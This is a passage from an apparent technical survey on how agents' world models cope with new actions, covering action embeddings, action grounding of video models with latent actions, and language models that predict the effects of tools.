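The third reason makes Meta-World a weak test of the model itself. Even with a perfect model of the arm, an agent can't determine from that model alone whether it should open a drawer or press a button. In the warehouse, engineers could give the robot the reward for opening the valve along with the command, and the model's quality would then matter more.

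The first two reasons do apply to an upgrade. Adding reconstruction helps with the second but not the first, because it doesn't add recordings of the valve in use.

### When the action set really grows

The experiments that add actions have mostly involved agents without a world model for planning. An early example is Chandak and colleagues' work on agents whose action set grows during their lifetime. Their method has three steps:

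1. After new actions arrive, the agent collects transitions and trains a network to work out which action caused each change from one state to the next. This needs no rewards.
2. The network passes each answer through a point in a space of actions, so that actions with similar effects tend to get nearby points.
3. The policy chooses a point in this space, and a separate function turns the point into one of the available commands. When the list of commands grows, only that function needs new parameters.

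One study tested its method on a maze with 256 possible moves of different lengths and directions, and on two simulated recommender systems built from click records, one for 1,498 video tutorials and the other for 1,843 software tools. Each test split the actions at random into five equal sets and released one set at a time. The better version of the method performed almost twice as well as either training a new policy after each release or adding new outputs to the old one.

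The random split made the problem easier than many upgrades, because moves released late would usually resemble moves released early. The method relies on Chandak and colleagues' assumption that nearby actions have similar effects, and their theory shows how demanding that assumption is. They prove that

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; R_{\max}\,\rho\, g.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much more reward an agent could get with every action it might ever receive than with the best use of its current ones. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in a step, $g$ measures the gaps between the available actions, and $\rho$ is the constant from the assumption.

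With a discount factor of 0.9, the right side of the bound is $90\,R_{\max}\,\rho\, g$. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the values of any two policies differ by at most $20 R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\rho\, g$ is below about 0.22. This means the new action's outcomes can differ from a neighbouring action's in no more than about 11% of cases, a condition that a slightly longer step in a maze might meet.

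### Showing the agent what a new tool does

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) gave their agent evidence about each new action before it had to use that action. Their main test was a set of physics puzzles with 2,111 tools, such as cannons, buckets and trampolines, which the agent places to guide a ball to a goal. For every tool, they recorded how a test ball behaved when it struck from different directions and at different speeds.

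A network learned to compress these recordings into a short description of each tool. It was trained to reconstruct the recordings, without using the puzzles' rewards. A policy then learned to choose tools from their descriptions. When given new tools, the agent computed their descriptions from new recordings and used the tools without further training.

This worked better than choosing the new tool whose description was closest to that of the old tool the policy would have chosen. Two tools can therefore be similar overall and still differ in what matters for the puzzle. Performance declined gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. The agent had reasonable success with entire classes of tools missing from its training, such as fans and conveyor belts, though its performance dropped more. Some failures came from getting a belt's direction wrong.

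Jain and colleagues also measured how much training the recordings saved. In one puzzle, an agent trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match their agent's immediate performance. A conventional policy with a newly initialized final layer needed more than 1 million. These figures exclude the work of recording the test balls, which has to be done for every new tool.

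In another of their tests, the new actions were unfamiliar five-step routes through a grid, which are new combinations of steps rather than unprecedented actions. The conveyor belts are closer to unprecedented at first, but the recordings show their effects before the agent has to act. The conveyor belt experiment therefore supports a limited form of the ambitious claim, that a model trained without rewards can represent a new action's effects well enough for good decisions if someone demonstrates them first. It doesn't suggest that the model could have known the effects without a demonstration.

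### Later work on growing action sets

In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) try to reduce the number of such demonstrations needed. Earlier work on the tool puzzles used 45 recordings per tool. To get more information from only a few recordings per tool, their method compares recordings of the same tool and of different tools. It also trains the policy on both real and artificial tool descriptions. They report that it significantly outperforms earlier methods when recordings are scarce, and they describe generalization to unseen actions as relatively underexplored.

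In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) let an agent explore each new set of actions without rewards before training its policy. As in Chandak and colleagues' method, a network learns to infer the action from the change it caused, and the policy uses the resulting representation. In a small grid world, the agent went from three actions to five and then seven. Its average return over all three tasks was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.94 for an agent that had every action throughout.

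The small gap between 0.86 and 0.90 is little evidence of how well either agent understood its new actions. An agent's old policy still works when it gains actions, so an agent that ignores the new ones misses only the extra reward they could have brought. The differences were larger when Pan and colleagues removed actions, which can leave a policy relying on actions that no longer exist. Their method then scored 0.80, compared with 0.52 for fine-tuning. When agents were tested on a larger action set before any training with it, their method performed about as well as CLEAR, which replays old experience.

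An agent can also fail to benefit from a new action because it no longer explores much. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid and introduced a jump over obstacles at episode 300 of 400. These agents store a value for each action in each square and have no model of transitions. Ordinary Q-learning agents rarely explored by then and kept to their old path. The paper's version added values of zero for the jump, returned exploration to its maximum and found a shorter route.

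(The 1.7-fold gain in learning efficiency that de la Rosa and colleagues report comes from a different experiment, in which the goal moved.)

The agent could learn about jumping without a broad model because its table already had a separate entry for every square, which preserved all the information that determined the result of a jump. A network that learned its own compressed states from old rewards might discard some of that information.

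### Later tests of broad models

Work in 2026 has begun to distinguish two kinds of broad training, predicting what will happen next and predicting what a specified action will cause. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compares three robot models that learn to predict video and actions. One of them, OneWM, also learns to predict the video that follows a given action. It outperformed the other two, including when test conditions differed from training.

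The other two models already learned from future video, so that alone does not explain the improvement. This supports the earlier distinction between passive and controllable models. However, the comparison did not include a value-aware loss, and it measured how well robots act with their existing commands.

Another approach is to put unusual actions into the training data. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a planner that tries out variations on a sequence of robot movements. To prepare the model for these variations, its developers added random noise to expert demonstrations and replayed them, so the data included less skilled movements and some possible failures. This addresses the weakness that He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose predictions were worst for moves the agent rarely made.

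In the developers' tests on new sequences of movements, the model generalized substantially better when it received the robot's joint positions as a picture of the arm's pose. Commands in that form may be easier for a model trained on images to use. This is useful for new combinations of movements, but a command to open a remote valve can't be represented this way because it doesn't correspond to an arm pose.

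*ShadowDancer* (2026) comes closer to a true action expansion. It describes a video model that infers a code for an action from a recording and can then generate the same action elsewhere. After training, the developers used game modifications to add a new character and a two-handed sword, which is swung rather than fired like the earlier weapons. They recorded walking, turning and sword attacks on one map and had the model reproduce them on maps it hadn't seen. Without retraining, it reproduced the character's gait and the swing of the sword, neither of which appeared in its training data.

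As with Jain and colleagues' tools, a demonstration showed the model the effect, and the model reproduced it in a new place. The evidence is limited to generated scenes, and no agent used the predictions to choose actions. A planner would also need to predict what the sword does to whatever it hits.

### The missing comparison

There is very little direct evidence on whether broad or decision-focused models work better when an agent gains an action. None of these experiments trains both kinds of model on the same data, adds the same action and measures how much new experience each agent needs to use it well. Anand and colleagues compare training losses but keep the actions fixed. Chandak, Jain, Pan, de la Rosa and their respective colleagues add actions to agents that don't plan with a world model, and *ShadowDancer* doesn't include a decision-focused model for comparison.

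A fair comparison would need a new action whose value depends on something the old rewards ignored, as the valve's value depends on the water level. If the new action were a faster drive, both models might already represent every distinction they need, and the result would depend more on their architectures than on what information they had kept. The researchers would also have to control whether the broad model's training data showed anyone using the valve. If only the broad model had been trained on such data, it could do better because it had already learned the valve's effect, because it had kept information about the water level, or both.

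## How much data does it take to connect a video model to new actions?

A broad model trained on footage of workers opening the valve may already predict where the water goes, but the robot can't use that prediction until action grounding links it to a command. Several research groups report that grounding takes little data from the robot.

A rough count shows why they could be right. Suppose an agent has eight commands, and a video model already distinguishes the eight things that can happen next. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to pair commands with outcomes, so picking the right one takes about 15 bits of information. One clear example of each command would be enough. An agent without a video model would also have to learn what each outcome looks like, which takes far more data. In practice, outcomes overlap and depend on the situation, so real systems need more than eight examples.

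### Adding recorded actions to a video model

The most direct method feeds actions into a video model wherever the recordings include them. In Dreamer 4, it works like this:

1. The model learns to predict the next frames of all the available video.
2. Where a recording lacks actions, a learned placeholder fills the action input, and the model has to allow for anything the player might do.
3. Where a recording includes actions, they fill the input, and the model learns to narrow its prediction to the futures that fit them.
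4. After training, the agent's own commands fill the input.

To find out how much action data a video model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, with mouse and keyboard actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. They gave each version 320 frames of a new recording and the player's next actions, then compared the 16 frames it predicted with the real ones.

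They used two standard measures of image similarity. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

An MSE of 0.001 gives 30 decibels, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

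With 10 hours of action labels, Dreamer 4 closed 53% of the PSNR gap between the version trained with no actions and the version trained with all of them, and 75% of the SSIM gap. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it closed 85% of the PSNR gap and 100% of the SSIM gap. The labelled hours were the first in the data set, so they came from fewer players and game worlds than a random sample would have.

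A second experiment tested whether grounding carries over to new places. The model trained on video of all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but received actions only for the Overworld, with its forests, deserts and oceans. In the other two, the lava-filled Nether and the End, it covered 76% of the distance in PSNR and 80% in SSIM. It needed the unlabelled video to do this, since its predictions from Nether scenes were poor when Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether footage.

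The experiment tested only known actions in new places. It gives some reason to think engineers could teach the robot about its valve by recording it only on empty tanks and relying on footage of workers for what happens with full ones. But opening a full tank does something quite different from opening an empty one, whereas pressing the forward key has much the same effect in the Nether as in the Overworld.

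The 10-hour result is closer to the case of a newly controllable action, because the model had already been trained on video showing the effects of the keys, without labels for which key caused them. But it learned a whole keyboard at once rather than adding one command to familiar ones. Hafner and colleagues used only image similarity to test the versions trained with few action labels. The agent that obtained diamonds had action labels for all 2,541 hours, and even then it succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes.

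### What the video teaches and what the robot data teach

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, went further by using a grounded model to control real robots. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the encoder's own description of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They call these recordings unlabelled, but the predictor receives the arm's actions.

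The system plans by looking for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. Without any reward or task-specific training, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The arms were the same make as the one in the recordings, so this too tested known actions in new places.

The video taught the encoder which differences between scenes to record, and the 62 hours of robot data taught the predictor everything it learned about the effects of commands. The result therefore supports the modest claim that a broad model retained enough distinctions between scenes for a small amount of robot data to be useful. It is weaker evidence that the video had already taught the model the effects of commands.

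In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the video model's predictions as well. Their system, Dianjing, starts from MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters. They freeze the generator and train additional parameters, equal to 0.34% of the model, on about 65 hours of video from two robots. Each command is 52 numbers for one robot and 14 for the other. Dianjing translates both into a shared format of 30 numbers, which describe where the two hands should be, how they should move and how far their grippers should close.

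They tested it on WorldOracle, a benchmark that compares a model's predictions with recordings of what real robots did when they carried out the same commands. The score combines whether objects end up in the right state, how faithful the area of contact looks, and whether the contact happens in the right place. Wang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

- The unmodified generator scored 24.5.
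- Training on the robot videos without actions raised the score to 38.7.
- Adding the actions raised it to 52.7.
- Concentrating the training on the noisiest stages of generation raised it to 61.2.
- Passing information from each generated clip to the next raised it to 63.3.

Half of the first 28 points came from learning what these robots and their surroundings look like and usually do, so comparing only the first and third scores would overstate the effect of action grounding. Actions helped most where a learned policy had chosen the robot's movements, adding 26 points after the videos alone had added 8.

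Wang and colleagues improved their model without more data by moving the training effort to the early, noisiest steps of generation. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The early steps settle where things are and how they move, and later steps mostly add texture. The number of hours of data a model needs for grounding therefore depends a good deal on how its developers use them.

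On the official test, Dianjing had the best score on four of five tracks, though its lead was tiny on two of them. On the fifth, long recordings of one robot, it came second with 56.4 against 62.6 for GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers trained it on thousands of hours of robot data. Dianjing's 65 hours don't include the video used to train MiniMax H3, the model it started from, which is much larger than most competitors' starting models. The result shows that a strong video model reduces the robot data needed, but 65 hours might not have been enough with a weaker one.

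### Inferring actions from pairs of frames

The second form of grounding invents action labels before any real ones are available. A latent action is a code that stands for whatever changed between two successive frames. Genie, a 2024 model that learned interactive environments from video, used such codes in place of recorded actions, and many later systems follow the same recipe:

1. An action encoder looks at two successive frames and produces a code $z$.
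2. A decoder receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
3. A larger video model trains on the same footage, with the codes as its actions.
4. The agent tries its real commands while a camera records the results. The encoder infers a code from each result, and the average code for a command becomes that command's starting value.
5. Further training on these labelled recordings adjusts the codes and part of the video model.

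A planner can't use the encoder directly, because the encoder needs a future frame to infer what happened. Step 4 replaces the encoder with a table that turns commands into codes. For continuous commands, such as joint movements, a small network replaces the table.

The encoder and decoder usually learn together by reducing a loss that Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, write, for one pair of frames, in essentially this form:

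$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x_t, x_{t+1})}\left[\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, z)\right] + \beta\, \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid x_t, x_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(z)\right).$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are the two frames. The first term penalizes a poor prediction of the second frame. The second term penalizes codes that carry a lot of information, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, the encoder could store the whole second frame in the code, and the decoder would only have to recover it.

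### How a code can record the wrong thing

Even with the penalty, this loss doesn't require the code to describe what the agent did. It rewards any information that helps predict the second frame and is missing from the first. If a forklift drives past while the robot turns, the code may describe the forklift, and may even describe it better than it describes the robot, because the forklift changes more pixels.

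The code can capture chance outcomes in the same way. In the earlier valve example, hidden pressure makes a hose burst 30% of the time. The first frame doesn't reveal whether it will burst, so the encoder can produce one code for a safe opening and another for a burst. A planner that searches over codes could then choose the safe one, as if the robot could control the pressure. Mapping the real command to the average of its codes removes that choice, but the decoder may never have trained on that average and may not predict a 30% chance of a burst from it.

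Another problem is that the loss never compares codes from different videos. Suppose every code from one warehouse had its sign flipped, and the decoder, which can recognize the warehouse in the first frame, flipped it back. The predictions and penalties would be the same. Opening a valve could therefore have the code 2 in one warehouse and −2 in another. An engineer who averaged examples from both would get 0, which might stand for doing nothing.

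*OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that shrinking the code removes more of the scene but also loses fine differences between actions. Recent work tries to avoid this trade-off by giving the code something else to match.

Jiang and colleagues use the effect of the action as a common reference. A frozen video encoder describes each frame of a short clip as a list of numbers $s_i$, and the average change over $K$ steps is

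$$\tau = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} (s_{i+1} - s_i) = \frac{s_K - s_0}{K}.$$

Training pushes the clip's average code, after a learned conversion, to point in the same direction as $\tau$. Two clips of someone walking forward should produce similar changes even if one shows a street and the other a corridor, so their codes become similar. In a test on game footage, a simple classifier was trained to predict the player's commands from the codes of first-person video. It then scored 0.63 out of 1 on third-person video, compared with 0.48 using codes from AdaWorld, an earlier latent-action model. One limitation is that the formula uses only the first and last frames, so if a robot opens a valve and closes it again within the clip, the change is close to zero.

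OnlyAct starts from the V-JEPA 2 encoder, whose code for two frames contains a lot of information about both the action and the scene. Li and colleagues cut out whatever moves between the frames and paste it onto a different background. They train the encoder to produce similar codes for the original and altered pairs, and different codes for two moments from the same video. When the camera moves, they can't swap the background, so they change only the colours.

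Li and colleagues then measured how well a linear formula could recover the true action from the code, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Over 12 data sets, OnlyAct averaged 0.49, against 0.35 for the unmodified encoder and 0.21 for the type of code used in DreamDojo, a large model trained mostly on human video. They retrained the competing methods on their own 168,000 pairs of frames, so the results compare methods for learning codes and don't measure DreamDojo at full size. The new codes revealed about as little of the scene as the older ones.

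Cutting out whatever moves still doesn't separate the robot's movements from the forklift's. Some record of what the agent did helps with this, and *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2026) uses one. Its model, LAC-WM, must be able to recover the recorded movement of a hand or gripper from each code. Without this requirement, the generated videos contained duplicated hands and floating objects. However, the pretraining data must include movement labels, which ordinary internet video lacks.

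### From one minute to thousands of trajectories

Jiang and colleagues used one minute of labelled data, the least in any of these experiments. Their model, Olaf-World, learned its latent actions from video of city walks and computer-generated scenes. They then connected it to eight commands in a game engine: move forward, back, left or right, and look up, down, left or right. They estimated the camera's movement in the generated video and compared it with the movement the commands should have produced.

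With one minute of labelled first-person video, rotation error was 0.47 for Olaf-World, 0.64 for AdaWorld and 1.28 for a model without latent-action pretraining. With two hours, the errors fell to 0.38, 0.38 and 0.45. Olaf-World with one minute of labels therefore had about the same error as the model without latent-action pretraining had with two hours, but the advantage of pretraining mostly disappeared when all three models had two hours. Small differences mean little here, since Olaf-World did slightly worse with five labelled videos than with one.

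These eight commands were about as easy to connect to a video model as any could be, because videos of city walks consist almost entirely of someone moving and looking around. When Jiang and colleagues tested the fully adapted model on pictures in unfamiliar styles, its rotation error rose to 1.22, almost the same as that of the model without latent-action pretraining.

Connecting a video model to a robot with hands is harder. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, nearly all from a collection covering homes, shops, factories and schools. They found that training the model to predict this video without actions made its physics more plausible with unfamiliar objects, but left it less responsive to commands after they adapted it to a robot. So they labeled all the video with latent actions. To adapt the model, they reset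 the layer that receives actions and retrained the model on a smaller set of recordings from the target robot.

They also explain why robot recordings are a poor source for this kind of learning. Most show experts performing tasks well, so they contain few examples of what follows an odd or mistaken movement, and a model trained on them may ignore a command to make one. Human video shows more varied behaviour, but a person's hand and a robot's gripper affect objects differently, and the model has to learn that difference from robot data.

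Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues directly tested adapting a model, LAC-WM, to a new body. They pretrained it on 50,000 recordings each of human hands, a two-armed humanoid robot and a single robot arm. They then adapted it to a robot that appeared in none of those recordings, using 7,265 simulated attempts at picking up objects and putting them down. The new robot had a many-jointed hand and took commands of 25 numbers.

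A separate policy proposed 500 movements at a time, and the world model helped choose among them by predicting which would come closest to a picture of the next step. The robot completed the task in 22% of attempts with LAC-WM, 18% with a world model that had no pretraining, and 15% with one pretrained on explicit movement commands. Averaging the policy's proposals instead gave 17%. Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues describe LAC-WM's lead over the explicit version as a 46.7% improvement, which is a relative figure for a difference of seven percentage points. Several thousand recordings of this same task produced a modest gain for a new body and a difficult hand.

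### The case for recording actions from the start

Latent actions make sense if recorded actions are scarce. In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that robotics now has enough recorded actions to do without latent ones. They pretrained their model, A2World, on about 2.16 million recordings from more than 20 kinds of robot, and translated every command into the positions of two arms and their grippers.

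They argue that an instruction such as "pick up the cup" is ambiguous because it fits many different movements, and so many different videos. The first frame and the exact movements largely determine the rest of the video, so a model given both mainly has to predict what the movements cause.

To test this, they trained another version on the same recordings, with written instructions in place of actions. They turned both versions into robot policies that predict video and actions together, as world action models such as DreamZero do, and trained them further on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The version pretrained with actions succeeded in 98.6% of attempts, and the version pretrained with text in 97.4%. When the lighting, layouts or camera positions were changed, the version pretrained with actions succeeded in 88.5% and the one pretrained with text in 85.8%. A policy that started from a general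 video model, with no robot pretraining, reached 80.2%.

Most of the improvement on the altered tasks therefore came from the robot recordings, and a smaller part from the actions in them. The comparison doesn't test latent actions, because neither version used them. LAC-WM's results seem to conflict with the benefit from actions, since pretraining on explicit commands didn't help there. One possible reason is that A2World's data come from robots whose commands fit a common format, whereas Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues mixed data from robots and human hands.

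A command that opens a remote valve does not fit the common formats of A2World and Dianjing, or *World Action Planner*'s pictures of the arm's pose. Engineers could add an input for it, but the pretraining on millions of arm movements would not have taught the model to use that input.

### Why a good picture is weak evidence of a good decision

PSNR and SSIM treat all parts of an image alike, so a model can raise its score more by improving the walls and floor than by getting right the one detail a decision depends on, as in the earlier example of the nine-pixel gauge.

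LAC-WM's tests showed a similar mismatch. On unfamiliar objects, pretraining with explicit commands raised PSNR, a measure of image quality, from 22.2 to 24.3, but the robot's success rate went from 18% to 15%, a difference within the margin of error.

PSNR can also fail to show whether a model follows commands at all. Li and colleagues adapted three models with different latent actions to driving footage, and their final PSNRs were within 0.01 decibels of one another. But the correlation between the commanded forward motion and the motion in the generated video was 0.93 for OnlyAct, 0.72 for DreamDojo's type of latent action and 0.63 for AdaWorld's. A car in traffic mostly continues its current motion, so a model can produce accurate frames even when commands have little effect on its output.

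Some tests are closer to decision-making. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall, by playing inside several models' predictions of Minecraft. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built, because it predicted what players usually do next rather than the effect of one more click.

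WorldOracle also improves on pixel comparison by checking contacts and final states. In one of its recordings, a robot hangs up a yellow towel. GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the arm movements correctly but wrongly predicted that the towel would stay on the table, while Dianjing predicted that it would hang. Even a high score doesn't show that a robot could use the model to choose actions well over many steps, when its choices lead it away from the recordings.

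### Which new actions have been cheap

The table collects the results with the kind of change that each one tested.

| System | Broad training data | Data with the agent's commands | Result and comparison | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues | 2,541 hours of Minecraft video | 10 hours | 53% of the PSNR gain and 75% of the SSIM gain from labelling everything | Newly controllable: the whole keyboard and mouse |
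| Dreamer 4 in the Nether and End | The same | Overworld only | 76% and 80% of those gains | Known actions in new places |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours | Picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that supplied no data | Known actions in new places |
| Olaf-World, Jiang and colleagues | City walks and rendered scenes | 1 minute | Rotation error 0.47, against 1.28 without latent actions | Newly controllable: eight move and look commands |
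| DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues | 44,711 hours of human video | Recordings of the target robot | 52.2 on WorldOracle's main track for one robot, against 73.5 for Dianjing | Newly controllable, with a new body |
| LAC-WM, Huang and colleagues | 150,000 human and robot recordings with movement labels | 7,265 simulated attempts | 22% success, against 18% without pretraining | Newly controllable, with a new body |
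| OnlyAct, Li and colleagues | Unlabelled video from several domains | A small labelled set | 0.93 correlation with commanded motion, against 0.72 for DreamDojo's type of code | Newly controllable: driving |
| Dianjing, Wang and colleagues | A pretrained 33-billion-parameter video generator | 65 hours from two robots | 73.5 on the same WorldOracle track, against 73.2 for GE-Sim 2.0 | Newly controllable: arm and gripper movements |
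| A2World, Huang and colleagues | 2.16 million robot recordings with actions | Simulated LIBERO tasks | 88.5% success on altered tasks, against 85.8% with text in place of actions | Known actions in changed conditions |

Video models have needed little extra data to use known actions in new places. Dreamer 4 needed no action labels from the Nether, and V-JEPA 2-AC needed no data from the new laboratories. Models have also needed little data to connect new actions that are ordinary movements common in the training video, such as walking, looking around and driving. Grasping with a new robot takes more data, from tens of hours to thousands of recordings, and there is limited evidence that the robot then makes better decisions.

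Hours of data are a misleading measure for an action the robot rarely takes, such as opening the valve. In 65 hours of arm movement, nearly every second shows a command and its effect. If the robot opens the valve once an hour, the same 65 hours contain only 65 examples, and if the tank is full 5% of the time, about three of those show a full tank. That may be plenty of data to learn which command opens the valve. Whether the model also predicts the flood depends on what it learned from watching workers, and no experiment here tested an action whose effect depends on a detail like how full the tank is.

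The evidence for new combinations consists only of examples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues show A2World following scripted arm movements of a kind absent from its training data, but they don't score those predictions separately. None of these studies tests an unused action or an unprecedented one. Latent codes offer no obvious way to reduce the data needed for an unprecedented action, because the encoder wasn't trained on the change it would have to encode. The closest case to an unprecedented action is still *ShadowDancer*'s two-handed sword, which required a demonstration.

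Data like Dreamer 4's would allow a direct test. Researchers could hide one command, such as the one that places a block, in every recording but keep the video. They could then reveal a few examples at a time and measure how many an agent needs to use the command well. If they repeated the test with the clips of that action also removed, the command would be an unprecedented action, and the difference between the two results would show how much the footage helped. They could run the same test on a decision-focused model trained on the original commands.

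## Can a language model predict the effects of an action it has only been told about?

A language model can predict what a new action does from a description, whereas a video model needs footage of similar effects or a demonstration. For example, the parcel-locker tool discussed earlier gives the warehouse's customer assistant an unprecedented action. Its documentation might state that a new reservation cancels any earlier one for the same parcel. The firm's logs contain no example of this, but a model that has learned English can predict the cancellation from that sentence.

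An engineer who knows that a welded plate blocks the valve can add a sentence about it to the manual. Unlike MuZero's model, a language model can take that sentence as input. Written descriptions are the most promising way to predict the effects of an unprecedented action without trying it.

### From documentation to a predicted result

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that this one objective teaches different things depending on the order of the text. In a log that gives a command and then its output, predicting the output means predicting the command's effect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* writes the prediction as

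$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

where $c$ is a prompt that includes the list of tools, $o$ stands for what the agent has observed so far, and $a$ stands for its actions, including the one it is considering. A new tool needs no new input layer, only another entry in $c$.

An agent can plan with such a model as follows:

1. The prompt lists the available tools with their documentation.
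2. The current state follows as text, such as a list of files or the buttons on a web page.
3. The agent proposes several actions.
4. For each one, the model writes the result it expects, sometimes several steps ahead.
5. A scorer, often the same model, rates the results, and the agent carries out the best action.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) does this on web pages with GPT-4o. In its example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. The model simulates two steps for each option, and the agent clicks "Electronics" because its simulated outcome scores highest. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) applies the idea to tools. Its agent drafts a series of calls, reads the simulated responses and revises the plan before making any real calls.

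A description covers only part of what determines a result. The locker tool's manual explains what a reservation does, but not which lockers are free. A model that has to produce a response will make one up. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) even prompts its simulator for "concrete, specific data". That makes sense for training agents on varied situations, but the invented data could mislead an assistant that is about to promise a customer locker 12.

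Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how missing facts affect a learned model of WebShop, a simulated online store. They let an agent based on GPT-4o shop inside the model and then replayed its actions in the store itself. The model had learned how the store worked but couldn't predict what it stocked, and the replayed actions succeeded only 56% as often as the agent did when it shopped in the store directly. The figure rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results.

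### What written rules add

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a description helps. The researchers split 31 text games into single moves, with every object and its properties written as structured text. In one game, for example, turning on a sink fills the cup below it. GPT-4 received the state, the action and, in some conditions, the game's rules, and had to write the next state. The first two columns of results give its accuracy when the state changed.

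| Rules in the prompt | Direct effect of the action | What the game does next | Score and end of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Written by a game's author | 77.1% | 38.6% | 81.8% |
| Written by a language model from the game's code | 76.1% | 44.1% | 92.1% |

Giving GPT-4 the rules improved its predictions of direct effects least, probably because the actions are everyday ones such as taking, putting and cooking, whose effects it could mostly guess. The rules helped most with predicting the scoring, which each game's author had invented. The games come from a public collection, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data, and this test doesn't show how it would handle an action that was new to it.

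GPT-4's scores are now out of date. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state exactly in 65% of cases without examples and 77% with three. A model with only 7 billion parameters reached 99.9% after training on 40,000 recorded games. It also remained accurate in new rooms and layouts, but the commands were the same as in training.

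Predicting the responses of software tools was much harder. None of the seven models that Li and colleagues prompted produced an exact match, with or without examples. Exact matching counts any difference in wording as an error, but scores on a measure of shared words also stayed below 14 out of 100. After training on 160,000 recorded responses, small models reached about 49% exact matches and 79 on the word measure. Accuracy was still rising with more data, which suggests that the models had much to learn about how tools respond that a prompt could not tell them.

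*Qwen-AgentWorld* scores predictions more leniently. A judge model compares each one with the real response on five criteria, without penalizing errors in details that no simulator could predict, such as timestamps. On tool calls, with full tool definitions in the prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69.9. The larger Qwen model scored 68.3 before it was trained as a simulator and 68.2 afterwards, although a smaller version gained seven points. A strong general model may therefore already use most of the information it can get from a tool's definition. The scores are average ratings, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of predictions were correct. The developers also separated training and test data by source rather than by tool, so the same tool could appear in both.

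### When the description is complete

A program's source code specifies what the program does far more exactly than a manual does. *CWM* (2025) presents Meta's Code World Model, which learned from execution traces. A trace records a program's variables after each line runs. The executed line is the action, and the variables are the state. If a function receives $x = 3$ and runs the line `y = x + 1`, the model should predict that $y$ becomes 4. The training traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026).

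CWM predicted more than 96% of individual steps exactly, both on a public benchmark of short functions and on its own held-out functions. These functions are like new combinations of actions an agent already knows, because the model may never have processed a given function but has processed every kind of statement in it, under the same rules of Python. This skill could help an assistant that has access to a new tool's code, as long as the tool doesn't depend on a database or service that the code calls but doesn't contain.

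### Making sure that the action is new

Showing that a language model has never encountered a tool is hard, because its training data may include the tool's manual, forum posts about it or a near copy. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) estimates familiarity by comparing a tool's documentation with that of the tools in its own training examples. *GTM* (2025) tests a model that simulates tool responses on unseen tools and reports strong generalization. Neither method rules out that a model learned about such tools during pretraining.

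Researchers can get around this by making up the rules. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models short programs, along with formal rules for how each statement changes the variables, and asked for the final values. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `7 + 3` gives 4. Another replaced the operators with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which were defined only in the rules. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model got the final values right.

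| Model | Usual meanings | Meanings swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |

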